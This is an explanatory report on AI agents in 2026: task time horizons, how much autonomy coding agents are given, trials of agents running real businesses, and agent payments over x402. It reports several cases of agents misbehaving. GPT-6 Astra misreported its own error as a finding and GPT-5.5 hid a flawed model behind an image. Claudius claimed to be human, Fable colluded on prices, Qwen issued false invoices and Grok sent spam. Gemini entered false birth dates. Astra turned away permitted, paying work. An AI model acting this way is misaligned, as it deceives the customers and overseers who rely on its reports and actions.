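If the failure rate falls during a task, the agent does better at very long tasks and worse at short ones. That is worse for most practical purposes, because a one-in-900 chance of success is still useless for a four-month project, and a 99% horizon of 50 seconds is much worse than one of 14 minutes. These figures are uncertain, since METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

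Zhao questions whether the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent's half-life is four hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the rest. The failure rate on each task is constant, but the agent fails most of the harder tasks early. The remaining tasks are mostly easy, so the average failure rate falls. METR's curve averages over many tasks, and Zhao proves that a curve of this kind can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works on a task or the average falls only because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard.

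Running each task twice can help show how much of the curve comes from differences between tasks. If all tasks of the same length were equally risky, the result of one run would not help predict the next. If some are much harder than others, the two runs will tend to end the same way, and the amount of agreement shows how much those differences contribute to the curve. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found evidence against a falling average failure rate within tasks for the five frontier models in the older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Both results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data, including that a long task is like a short one continued for longer.

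The answer affects how to organise a long job. If the failure rate falls within a task, each restart sends the agent back to the riskiest part. With k at 0.6, the chance of completing an eight-hour piece drops from 71% to 63%, and the plan with five attempts per piece succeeds 55% of the time instead of 82%. If tasks simply differ in difficulty, restarting doesn't add this risk, and it is more useful to find out in advance which pieces are hard. In both cases, the plan with retries is far more likely to succeed than the undivided attempt, so the case for checkpoints holds under either explanation.

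### How long people leave coding agents alone

The February 2026 Anthropic study of autonomy discussed earlier also measured the length of Claude Code's turns, or how long it works after each instruction before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The longest turns changed more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell to about 42 minutes.

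Anthropic suggests that the decline may have happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Both would also make the earlier rise harder to interpret, because a percentile across all users can move when the users change, even if nobody changes their habits. Anthropic can't separate these effects. The rise stayed smooth when new models came out, so better models probably weren't the only cause.

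People with more experience of Claude Code let it do more without approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of that increase may be because people who never came to trust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. New users may also not have changed the default setting, which requires approval for every action.

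Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Someone who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible for programmers who have the agent's output on screen, but much less can be inferred about agents that start on a timer overnight, when the user is probably not watching.

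Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of these stops. Only 11% were to get approval before acting. Some of this behaviour comes from training, so a developer could make its agents run for longer just by training them to ask less.

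Anthropic believes people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its best evidence comes from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well, and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. The low success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI suggest another reason for caution, since users who check every few minutes may have learned that unattended agents often go wrong.

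Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those on how to do it. A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work, with Claude taking around ten actions in each round and occasionally more than 100. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt when the user was an expert in the subject and about five when the user was a novice.

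People are delegating a lot of work, but in short stretches and towards goals they keep restating. Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying programs and monitoring systems, grew from 14% to 21%. This may be an early sign of more persistent use, since continuous running is most useful for that kind of work. The growth could also come from people checking on a system for ten minutes and closing the session.

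### Running many agents at once

OpenAI's research organisation uses agents far more heavily. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the ratio had been below one. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this comes to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The figure includes sub-agents and agents that run in parallel, and it doesn't measure how much agents produced or how long any single agent ran. One agent-workday could be a single eight-hour run or 96 runs of five minutes.

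By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the August one, because people don't work every calendar day. For a researcher who works five days a week, it equals about eight agent-workdays per human workday, which also means each researcher had nearly two agents running at any moment, averaged over day and night. At peak times, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

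Nobody can approve every step that 16 agents take, so people have to rely on automatic checks or look at results afterwards. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of the text their agents produced was high-level planning. Infobae reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, where "led" means that it could do most of a task from a general instruction under a person's supervision. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy.

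The value of agent use at OpenAI also rose quickly.

| Agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

TechRadar gives the September figures, and the others come from OpenAI's two reports. All the figures show what a customer would pay for the same amount of use. OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't buy them at that price, so its researchers have much less reason to economise than anyone else. Other companies have already restricted their use of AI. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped staff spending. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks. For most firms, the cost of running agents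 all day may limit persistence sooner than a lack of trust does, although prices are falling. ITPro cites an index on which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents in early September.

### How many agents are there outside software?

Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and online commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most. Anthropic sampled individual calls, and a coding agent may make hundreds of them to finish one job, while a booking agent needs only a handful. Agents that work outside software therefore probably make up a larger share of all agents than of the sampled calls, but we can't calculate that share from these data.

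Anthropic can't say how many agents its customers run, either, because it has no reliable way to tell which requests come from the same agent. A thousand requests could come from one agent that has run all week or from a thousand that each ran for a second. The *AI Agent Index* counts products rather than running agents, and GitHub counts people who bookmarked or copied some code. Counting agents would require combining the records of model providers with those of the companies that host the scaffolds, and would still miss agents running on people's own computers.

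Independent evidence on how companies use agents is less dramatic than OpenAI's figures. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Anthropic, found that the agents companies used regularly tended to be simple and supervised by people. In Anthropic's own sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest goals but 67% for the most complex. Claude made these classifications and sometimes found a person where there was none, so people were probably involved less often than these figures suggest.

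### How far to trust the companies' figures

Only AI companies can see most of this activity, and they sell the products they are describing. This matters little for simple measurements, because OpenAI knows how many hours its agents ran and Anthropic knows when a turn began and ended. Judgements about whether a task succeeded, how hard it was or who made a decision are weaker evidence, because they usually come from the company's own model reading a transcript.

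The companies also choose what to publish. In July, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes and hard to generalise from. OpenAI has since repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an article making the commercial case for its products. The figure may be accurate but still mislead readers who take it as a measure of output. Some of the published findings are unflattering to the companies, which makes the rest more believable. OpenAI disclosed a 25% success rate on one kind of coding, and Anthropic disclosed that its longest turns had become shorter.

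The largest gap in the evidence is data on unattended agents. Anthropic's figures on turn length, approvals and planning decisions all come from interactive sessions, in which a person types instructions and reads replies. The June study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and has made a priority for future work. An agent that a timer starts every half hour would normally be excluded. So although the 45-second median is good evidence of how people work alongside a coding agent, we can learn almost nothing from it about how many agents now run unattended.

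## Can an agent do paid work or run a business at a profit?

Agents are getting much better at doing paid work, but in the latest trial every business they ran lost money, largely because finding customers cost more than those customers paid. Researchers have tested the quality of agents' work on jobs that people had already done for pay. A few companies have gone further and given agents a bank account and a business to run, which also lets outsiders see what agents do when nobody approves their steps.

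### Work to an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its own staff do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scores the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and only a score of 100% means it could hand the task to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

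Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

A model that scores 82% can't take over 82% of the work, because one missed requirement can spoil the rest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone would have had to check the whole experiment to notice the error, and then run it again.

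The November result also slightly understates what models can do, because Epoch removes tasks that models have learned. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

### Freelance projects

Agents have improved faster on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D modelling and data analysis. Each agent gets the client's original brief and files. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

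When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.25% (99 projects) and Claude Opus 5.5 21.25%, according to *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País.

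July's jump came from an improved scaffold as well as better models, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The testers added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. They allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50.

The projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. An agent that spent the full $150 budget on every project and collected $600 for each accepted one would roughly break even if clients accepted a quarter of its work. Fable 5's acceptance rate was below that in July, but Fable 5.2 would easily exceed it at the same cost. The real threshold is higher if agents succeed mainly at the lower-paid projects, and the estimate leaves out platform fees and the damage rejected work does to a freelancer's reputation.

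People needed a median of 11.5 hours for these projects, but 新智元 notes that, unlike in software, the longer ones were not reliably harder for agents. METR's time horizons therefore can't be applied to freelance work in general.

Agents are also bad at judging whether their work is good enough to send. When the testers used AI judges instead of people, the AI judges put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator to cover for a flawed 3D model. A judge had to open the model in the right software to see its flaws, and agents are weak at using such software. An agent selling this kind of work without human checks would send many clients work they would reject.

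The index also starts after a freelancer's hardest commercial step. Its clients have already decided to buy, written a brief and set a price.

### Shops with customers nearby

In Project Vend, Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The first version of the agent, called Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money even though its customers were in the building. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* describes how staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes below cost. At one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

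In a second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and tried two remedies. The first, a supervising agent with the title of chief executive, cut discounts by 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled, and the supervisor approved lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused. Much of the money therefore probably still went to the same customers. The second remedy, fixed procedures, worked better. Anthropic prompted Claudius to check costs and delivery times with its tools before quoting a price, and its prices rose to more realistic levels.

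Andon Labs, the start-up that set up the shop with Anthropic, soon had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and can pay Andon's staff to restock the machines. In June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the business at Anthropic had gone so well that "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson was judging his own project, but his view is consistent with the improvement in the second phase.

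Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages one vending machine for a simulated year. The agent handles stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers. Some suppliers are hostile and some deliveries go wrong. A model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other benchmarks listed in Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2026), so the test is unusually good at exposing agents that lose track of what they are doing. Leading models have turned the $500 into several thousand dollars.

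Agents that do well at other work do not always do well in the simulation. Claude Fable 5, which did best at freelance work in July, underperformed on Vending-Bench and colluded with other sellers on prices in most runs, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence.

### A shop and a café with rent and staff

In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a payment card and two employees. Luna stocked the shop with candles, books, cards and snacks.

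After four months, the shop was down $62,000 and had three employees, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times. One employee said they had to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Luna, the AI agent running the shop, had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times without consequence. Luna also posted one person's salary in a public channel and offered another an advance through a payment service where it had no account.

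Four months of losses don't show that the shop will fail. New shops often lose money while they buy their first stock and wait for regular customers, and four months' rent alone was $30,000. There was also no comparable human-run shop to measure it against. But the management errors are still evidence about the agent's ability to run a shop, since any shop loses sales when it closes for lack of staff. At the average rate of loss over the first four months, the remaining $38,000 would have lasted about ten weeks.

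Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. Early sales were small, though PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented the first two weeks as a success. Distill Intelligence records sales of 44,000 kronor, a little under $5,000, and another early count put them at $5,700 against more than $16,000 spent from a budget of about $21,000. Much of that spending may have gone on opening the café, so the early figures are a weak guide to its results in a normal month. Mona also lost money on an event it accepted for publicity.

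### Businesses that start without customers

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave agents less money and harder conditions. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over a live iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to grow it, with a computer, an email account and $350. It made some legitimate improvements to the app, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no revenue. The agent spent about $100, and Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447.

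Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial that followed in September, in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent paused itself for most of the trial, and one stayed idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

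The agents spent about $360 on purchases, but the computing to run them cost around $2,800, or $400 per agent. Most trials leave this cost out of the result, though for a business this small it can be larger than everything else combined.

### MMM-Bench

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published on 5 December 2026, is the best test so far of whether current models can build a business from scratch. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business, or $15,000 in total.

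The agents worked through Pion, Andon Labs' platform for autonomous companies. Each business received a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The agents could also start sub-agents. They had to think of a product, build a website, advertise it and deliver to real customers.

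The rules prevented much of what had gone wrong at Bottleneck Labs. Agents could not contact strangers who hadn't asked to hear from them. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs allowed no human help, but GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for it. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

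| Five businesses per model | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Revenue | $698 | $0 | $128 |
| Total loss | $1,013 | $447 | $1,282 |
| Average loss per business | $203 | $89 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $95 and $503 | $18 and $254 | $130 and $311 |
| Spending (revenue plus loss) | $1,711 | $447 | $1,410 |
| Revenue per dollar spent | 41 cents | 0 | 9 cents |

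All 15 businesses lost money. Together they took in $825.91 from 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of computing.

Fable's best-selling businesses offered useful but mundane services. One prepared the energy-code reports that builders need for permits. It made four sales totalling $316 but lost $134. Another made funeral programmes on the day they were ordered. It took $338 from two customers but lost $503, about half of Fable's total loss.

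### Why the model that sold nothing came first

Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit, and all three lost money on average. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank for 77 hours would have ranked above them with a profit of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra came closest to doing this. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, in one case even though the Santa actor was available in time.

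Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That was true in this trial, but Astra had little evidence for it. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports Andon Labs' remark that Astra based its conclusion more on pessimism than on data. Fable spent about $156 per sale. At that rate, Astra's $325 of advertising across five businesses would have brought in about two customers, so getting none could easily have been bad luck.

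Revenue per dollar spent is more useful than the size of the loss for predicting whether agents will run businesses, though an owner choosing between these results would sensibly take the $89 loss. An agent that gets back 41 cents per dollar needs to earn about two and a half times as much per dollar to cover its spending. Astra made no sales, so its result provides no such estimate.

### How close is Fable to breaking even?

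Andon Labs concludes that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Fable's advertising figures partly support this. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of people who clicked on its adverts bought something. Faisal puts the typical rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. If Fable had matched that rate with the same clicks and prices, it would have made about 26 sales and taken in roughly $1,640. It spent $1,711, so it would still have lost about $14 per business.

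That is close, but it leaves out the cost of computing. If running each business for three days had cost $400, as it did on average at Bottleneck Labs, Fable would have needed another $2,000 in revenue. The actual bill could be quite different, since models and their prices differ and an idle agent uses little computing. But these businesses were so small that almost any serious use of a frontier model would have wiped out their margin. A larger business could spread the cost over more sales.

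The trial was also too short to measure profit in the usual sense. A new business pays for its website and first adverts straight away, while reviews, repeat customers and unpaid search traffic come later. The 77-hour trial therefore included nearly all the early costs but almost none of the later benefits. The early December timing also mattered, because several businesses sold Christmas products that would have had few buyers in February.

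With five businesses per model, one bad idea can move the averages a lot. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would fall from $203 to $128. The difference in sales is more convincing, since four of Fable's five businesses sold something and only one of the other ten did. The trial shows that current agents can open a business, take card payments and deliver to strangers within days. But the agents differed in honesty. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have, while Fable refused to enter a false birth date.

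### Which failures have eased?

Memory loss was the most damaging problem in early simulations. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments*, most older models struggled badly once a conversation ran to thousands of turns. Newer models do better but still get worse as the run goes on. Luna's employees complained about its forgetfulness. MMM-Bench hardly tested memory loss, because three days is too short for notes to become badly outdated.

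Agents have also lost money by giving in to people. Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who pushed for one, and a year later Luna did much the same with time off. Project Vend's AI supervisor had a similar weakness. The clearest improvement came from procedures that Claudius had to follow before it quoted a price. Newer models can refuse firmly, as Fable did with the birth date and Astra did with customers it should have served. But a sign-up form doesn't put repeated pressure on an agent, and buyers who arrive from an advert and pay the listed price put little pressure on it.

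The first version of Claudius sold some items below cost, while Fable lost money mainly by paying too much to find buyers. That is a more ordinary mistake, which people who start businesses also make. Fable can see what each click costs and how many people buy, so it could correct this in a longer trial, but none of these results shows whether it would.

Passivity shows the least sign of easing. It was widespread among the seven models at Bottleneck Labs, and Astra, one of the strongest models available, was the most passive of the three in MMM-Bench. Some of this may be sensible, since an agent that expects to lose money on every advert should stop buying them. But an agent that pauses for 40 of its 72 hours is also failing to look for a better plan. More forceful instructions are a risky remedy. When Bottleneck Labs told its agents to make as much money as possible, they produced false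 invoices and spam, and passivity was still widespread.

### Why simulated profit has not carried over

Vending-Bench 2 simulates customers who buy drinks if the agent stocks them at a reasonable price, so a year's profit depends mostly on purchasing carefully and remembering what was ordered. The agents in MMM-Bench could do both and still fail, because nobody had any reason to visit a new website until the agent paid for an advert.

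An agent's success depends less on whether the money is real than on whether it is supplied with customers. The office vending machines take real money, and Petersson says that business now does well. Its customers walk past the machines every day, much as they do in the simulation. The Remote Labor Index also supplies the agent with a client, and the success rate there has risen sixteenfold in about a year.

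The simulation also lacks several other obstacles. Its suppliers may cheat, but they don't ask for a date of birth or require someone to accept terms of service, both of which held up agents in MMM-Bench. The simulated business has no employees who request time off. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) also lists being manipulated among the main failures in Andon Labs' real deployments. People who deal with the same agent every day can learn how to manipulate it and tell one another, as Anthropic's staff did.

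Part of the gap comes from the length of the trials. A simulated business has a year to earn back its starting costs, while the longest real result with published losses covers four months. Longer real trials would probably narrow the gap for any business that sells at a sensible margin and keeps its customers.

A company that already has customers could avoid the hardest part, finding buyers, by having an agent only fill orders, manage stock or answer enquiries. The agent would still be economically active, and the company could make money from it well before an agent could make money on its own.

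## How do agents pay, and how much money passes through them?

Each business in Andon Labs' December trial had a debit card, but agents can also pay in digital dollars. Public records show that agents and other software make millions of these digital payments a month, worth very little in total. When an agent shops for a person, the person usually still makes the purchase.

### Paying by card

Suppose the paper agent is ready to order 20 reams for $110. It could type the manager's card number into the supplier's website, but the supplier couldn't tell it from a thief with a stolen card, and it could spend far more than the manager intended. Card networks and technology companies have therefore written protocols, or shared technical rules, for giving an agent narrower permission. A purchase that combines several of them would go roughly like this:

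1. The manager links a card to the agent. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number for that agent to use. Mastercard Agent Pay does this with "Agentic Tokens".
2. The manager sets limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts them in a "mandate", a digitally signed instruction. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, a mandate can set a price ceiling, a time window and the actions the agent may take, so the manager can be absent when it buys.
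3. The agent contacts the supplier's website with a digital signature that identifies it. Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol on an existing web standard for such signatures, so shops need to change little.
4. The agent hands over the token. The supplier passes it to the manager's bank, which approves the payment if the token is genuine and the purchase is within the limits.
5. If the manager disputes the order, there is a record to consult. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links what the customer authorised to what the agent did.

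AP2 uses separate mandates for the customer's intent, the contents of the cart and the payment, according to *Introduction and Taxonomy*, an online guide to these protocols. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in September 2025, has a narrower purpose. Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) explains that it connects AI assistants to shops so that users can complete purchases inside a conversation.

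The manager's money stays in the manager's account until the bank pays the supplier. The agent only ever has permission to spend it.

### Paying by stablecoin

The most widely used alternative is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. Payments are in stablecoins, almost always USDC. Stablecoins are digital tokens on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that are meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The agent has a wallet, software that holds the cryptographic key for authorising transfers.

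The protocol takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a code that engineers reserved in 1997 for charging for web pages and that hardly anyone used. Suppose the paper agent wants a price comparison from a data service that charges two cents:

1. The agent requests the data.
2. The service's server returns code 402 with the price, an address to pay and the stablecoins it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer two cents, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
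4. A payment processor called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The server releases the data.

The agent needs no account with the service, and the protocol doesn't require a person to approve anything, though software built on top of it may. For example, Base MCP, a tool launched in May 2026 for agents on Coinbase's Base blockchain, requires the user to confirm every payment. CryptoSlate estimates that each confirmation takes 5 to 15 seconds, or 3 to 10 cents of the user's time at $25 an hour. That is more than the data in this example costs, so approving a budget makes more sense than approving each purchase.

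### Why card fees rule out tiny payments

Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments is 2.9% plus 30 cents (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy*). On the $110 paper order, the fee is $3.49, or about 3%. On the two-cent price comparison, it is 30 cents, or 15 times the price. The seller loses money on any sale below about 31 cents.

Stablecoin payments are much cheaper, though not free. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the network fees for 136.7 million x402 payments at $356,000, or $143,000 using a larger sample of receipts. That is about a tenth to a quarter of a cent per payment, which would still use up the whole price of a data request that sells for a tenth of a cent. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, avoids this problem by grouping payments into a session. The blockchain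 records only two transactions per session, one to open it and one to settle it, however many payments the agent makes.

Grouping payments can work for cards too. A customer who buys $20 of credit from a data service pays one fee of 88 cents and can then make a thousand two-cent requests. This suits an agent that uses the same few services every day. It doesn't suit an agent that buys once from each of a hundred new sellers, which is where x402 is most useful.

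### How much money passes through x402?

Published totals differ widely, even though anyone can inspect the blockchain. Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* summarises a study by Visa and the analytics firm Artemis, which counted 109.6 million transactions worth $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026. That is about 14 cents each, although Visa's summary gives the average as a fraction of a cent. Coinbase reported 165 million transactions and $50 million in the same month, according to TFTC. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a still higher total from the research firm Keyrock.

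| Count of x402 payments | Coverage | Transactions | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, from TFTC | To April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 30 cents |
| Keyrock, from OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa and Artemis, adjusted | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base only, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
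| Hodge | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

The Visa and Artemis figures are lower because they are "adjusted" to leave out test payments and wash trading, in which someone pays themselves or an accomplice to make a service look busy. Artemis keeps its exact rules secret so that projects can't evade them. According to Four Pillars, Artemis classed an average of 64% of transactions as "gamed" from November 2025 to February 2026, and 90% on one day.

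Monthly Artemis figures reported in the press don't fit the count of 109.6 million transactions. CryptoSlate puts the busiest month, December 2025, at 4.85 million adjusted transactions, and twelve months at that level would total only 58 million. The two counts most likely used different filters, since Artemis keeps refining its rules. If the $15.0 million came from the stricter filter, the average payment was at least 26 cents, not 14. CryptoSlate's average of 52 cents for May 2026 also doesn't match its own totals for that month, which give 41 cents.

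Unadjusted monthly counts are far larger and vary widely. Ling and colleagues' data show about 4 million payments on Base in October 2025, 64 million in November and 43 million in December. Dune, a blockchain data company, counted 3.6 million for October at the time, which supports the low October figure.

Later counts show many payments but little money. Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or an average of 5.5 cents each. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* reports 8.7 million payments in the busiest week of 2026, worth about $368,000. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) cites the analytics firm Chainalysis, which counted 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September. This is barely above Ling and colleagues' total for June, so Chainalysis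 must be using a narrower definition, and subtracting one total from the other would give a false growth rate.

Artemis's figure for adjusted monthly payment value fell 77%, from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. The adjusted number of transactions also fell sharply but had recovered to 2.89 million by May. Visa and Artemis later estimated the adjusted total value since launch at $19 million, with about 4,000 wallets responsible for 90% of the spending.

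By Jin and colleagues' figures, all x402 payments on Base total about $21,300 a day. By October, one OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile was using AI computing worth more than that every day at list prices.

### How many of these payments come from agents?

Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of one another. An operator called lnpay funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own address. That address sent 98% of the money back to the original funder.

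On Base, 21% of payments were provably fictitious, 64% went between linked wallets, and 15% went to someone outside the payer's group. Some of the payments between linked wallets may reflect real business, such as a wallet company recording purchases by its own customers. Of the $44.1 million paid, 54% was fictitious, so at most $20.3 million could be genuine. Payments that demonstrably went from unconnected payers to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue came to $187,861. The genuine total could be anywhere between that amount and $20.3 million, because many legitimate sellers may not be listed.

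Faking payments was cheap because facilitators were paying the network fees, and it could raise a service's place in public rankings, which order services by number of transactions. Payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging for each one on 1 January 2026, though some of the biggest fake campaigns were winding down that month anyway.

A genuine payment may not come from an AI agent, since an ordinary script can follow the same steps and leave an identical record. Hodge, of the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, tried to separate agand script payments. He first removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. About 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents under a loose test, which looked for small payments of varying size. Only 0.6% passed a stricter test, which also required activity over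 several months, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or purchases from more than one seller.

These shares amount to between about $150,000 and $1.9 million since May 2025. They are probably too low, because an agent that buys the same report at the same price every morning would count as a script. But they would have to be too low by a very large factor for x402 to be evidence of a big agent economy.

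The timing of payments also suggests that few of the genuine customers are agents working around the clock. Wallets paying for services in the catalogue make many more payments at some hours than at others, as people do, while the fictitious and linked wallets pay at a nearly constant rate. A person may well be starting the genuine customers' software and stopping it at the end of the day.

Chainalysis found that the largest category of purchase was the use of other AI models, followed by data and search services, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). About 87% of payments were for ten cents or less. The mix of purchases can change quickly. In Hodge's monthly breakdown, much of the money in late 2025 went to speculation, apparently the creation of "meme" cryptocurrencies, and AI services became prominent again only in mid-2026.

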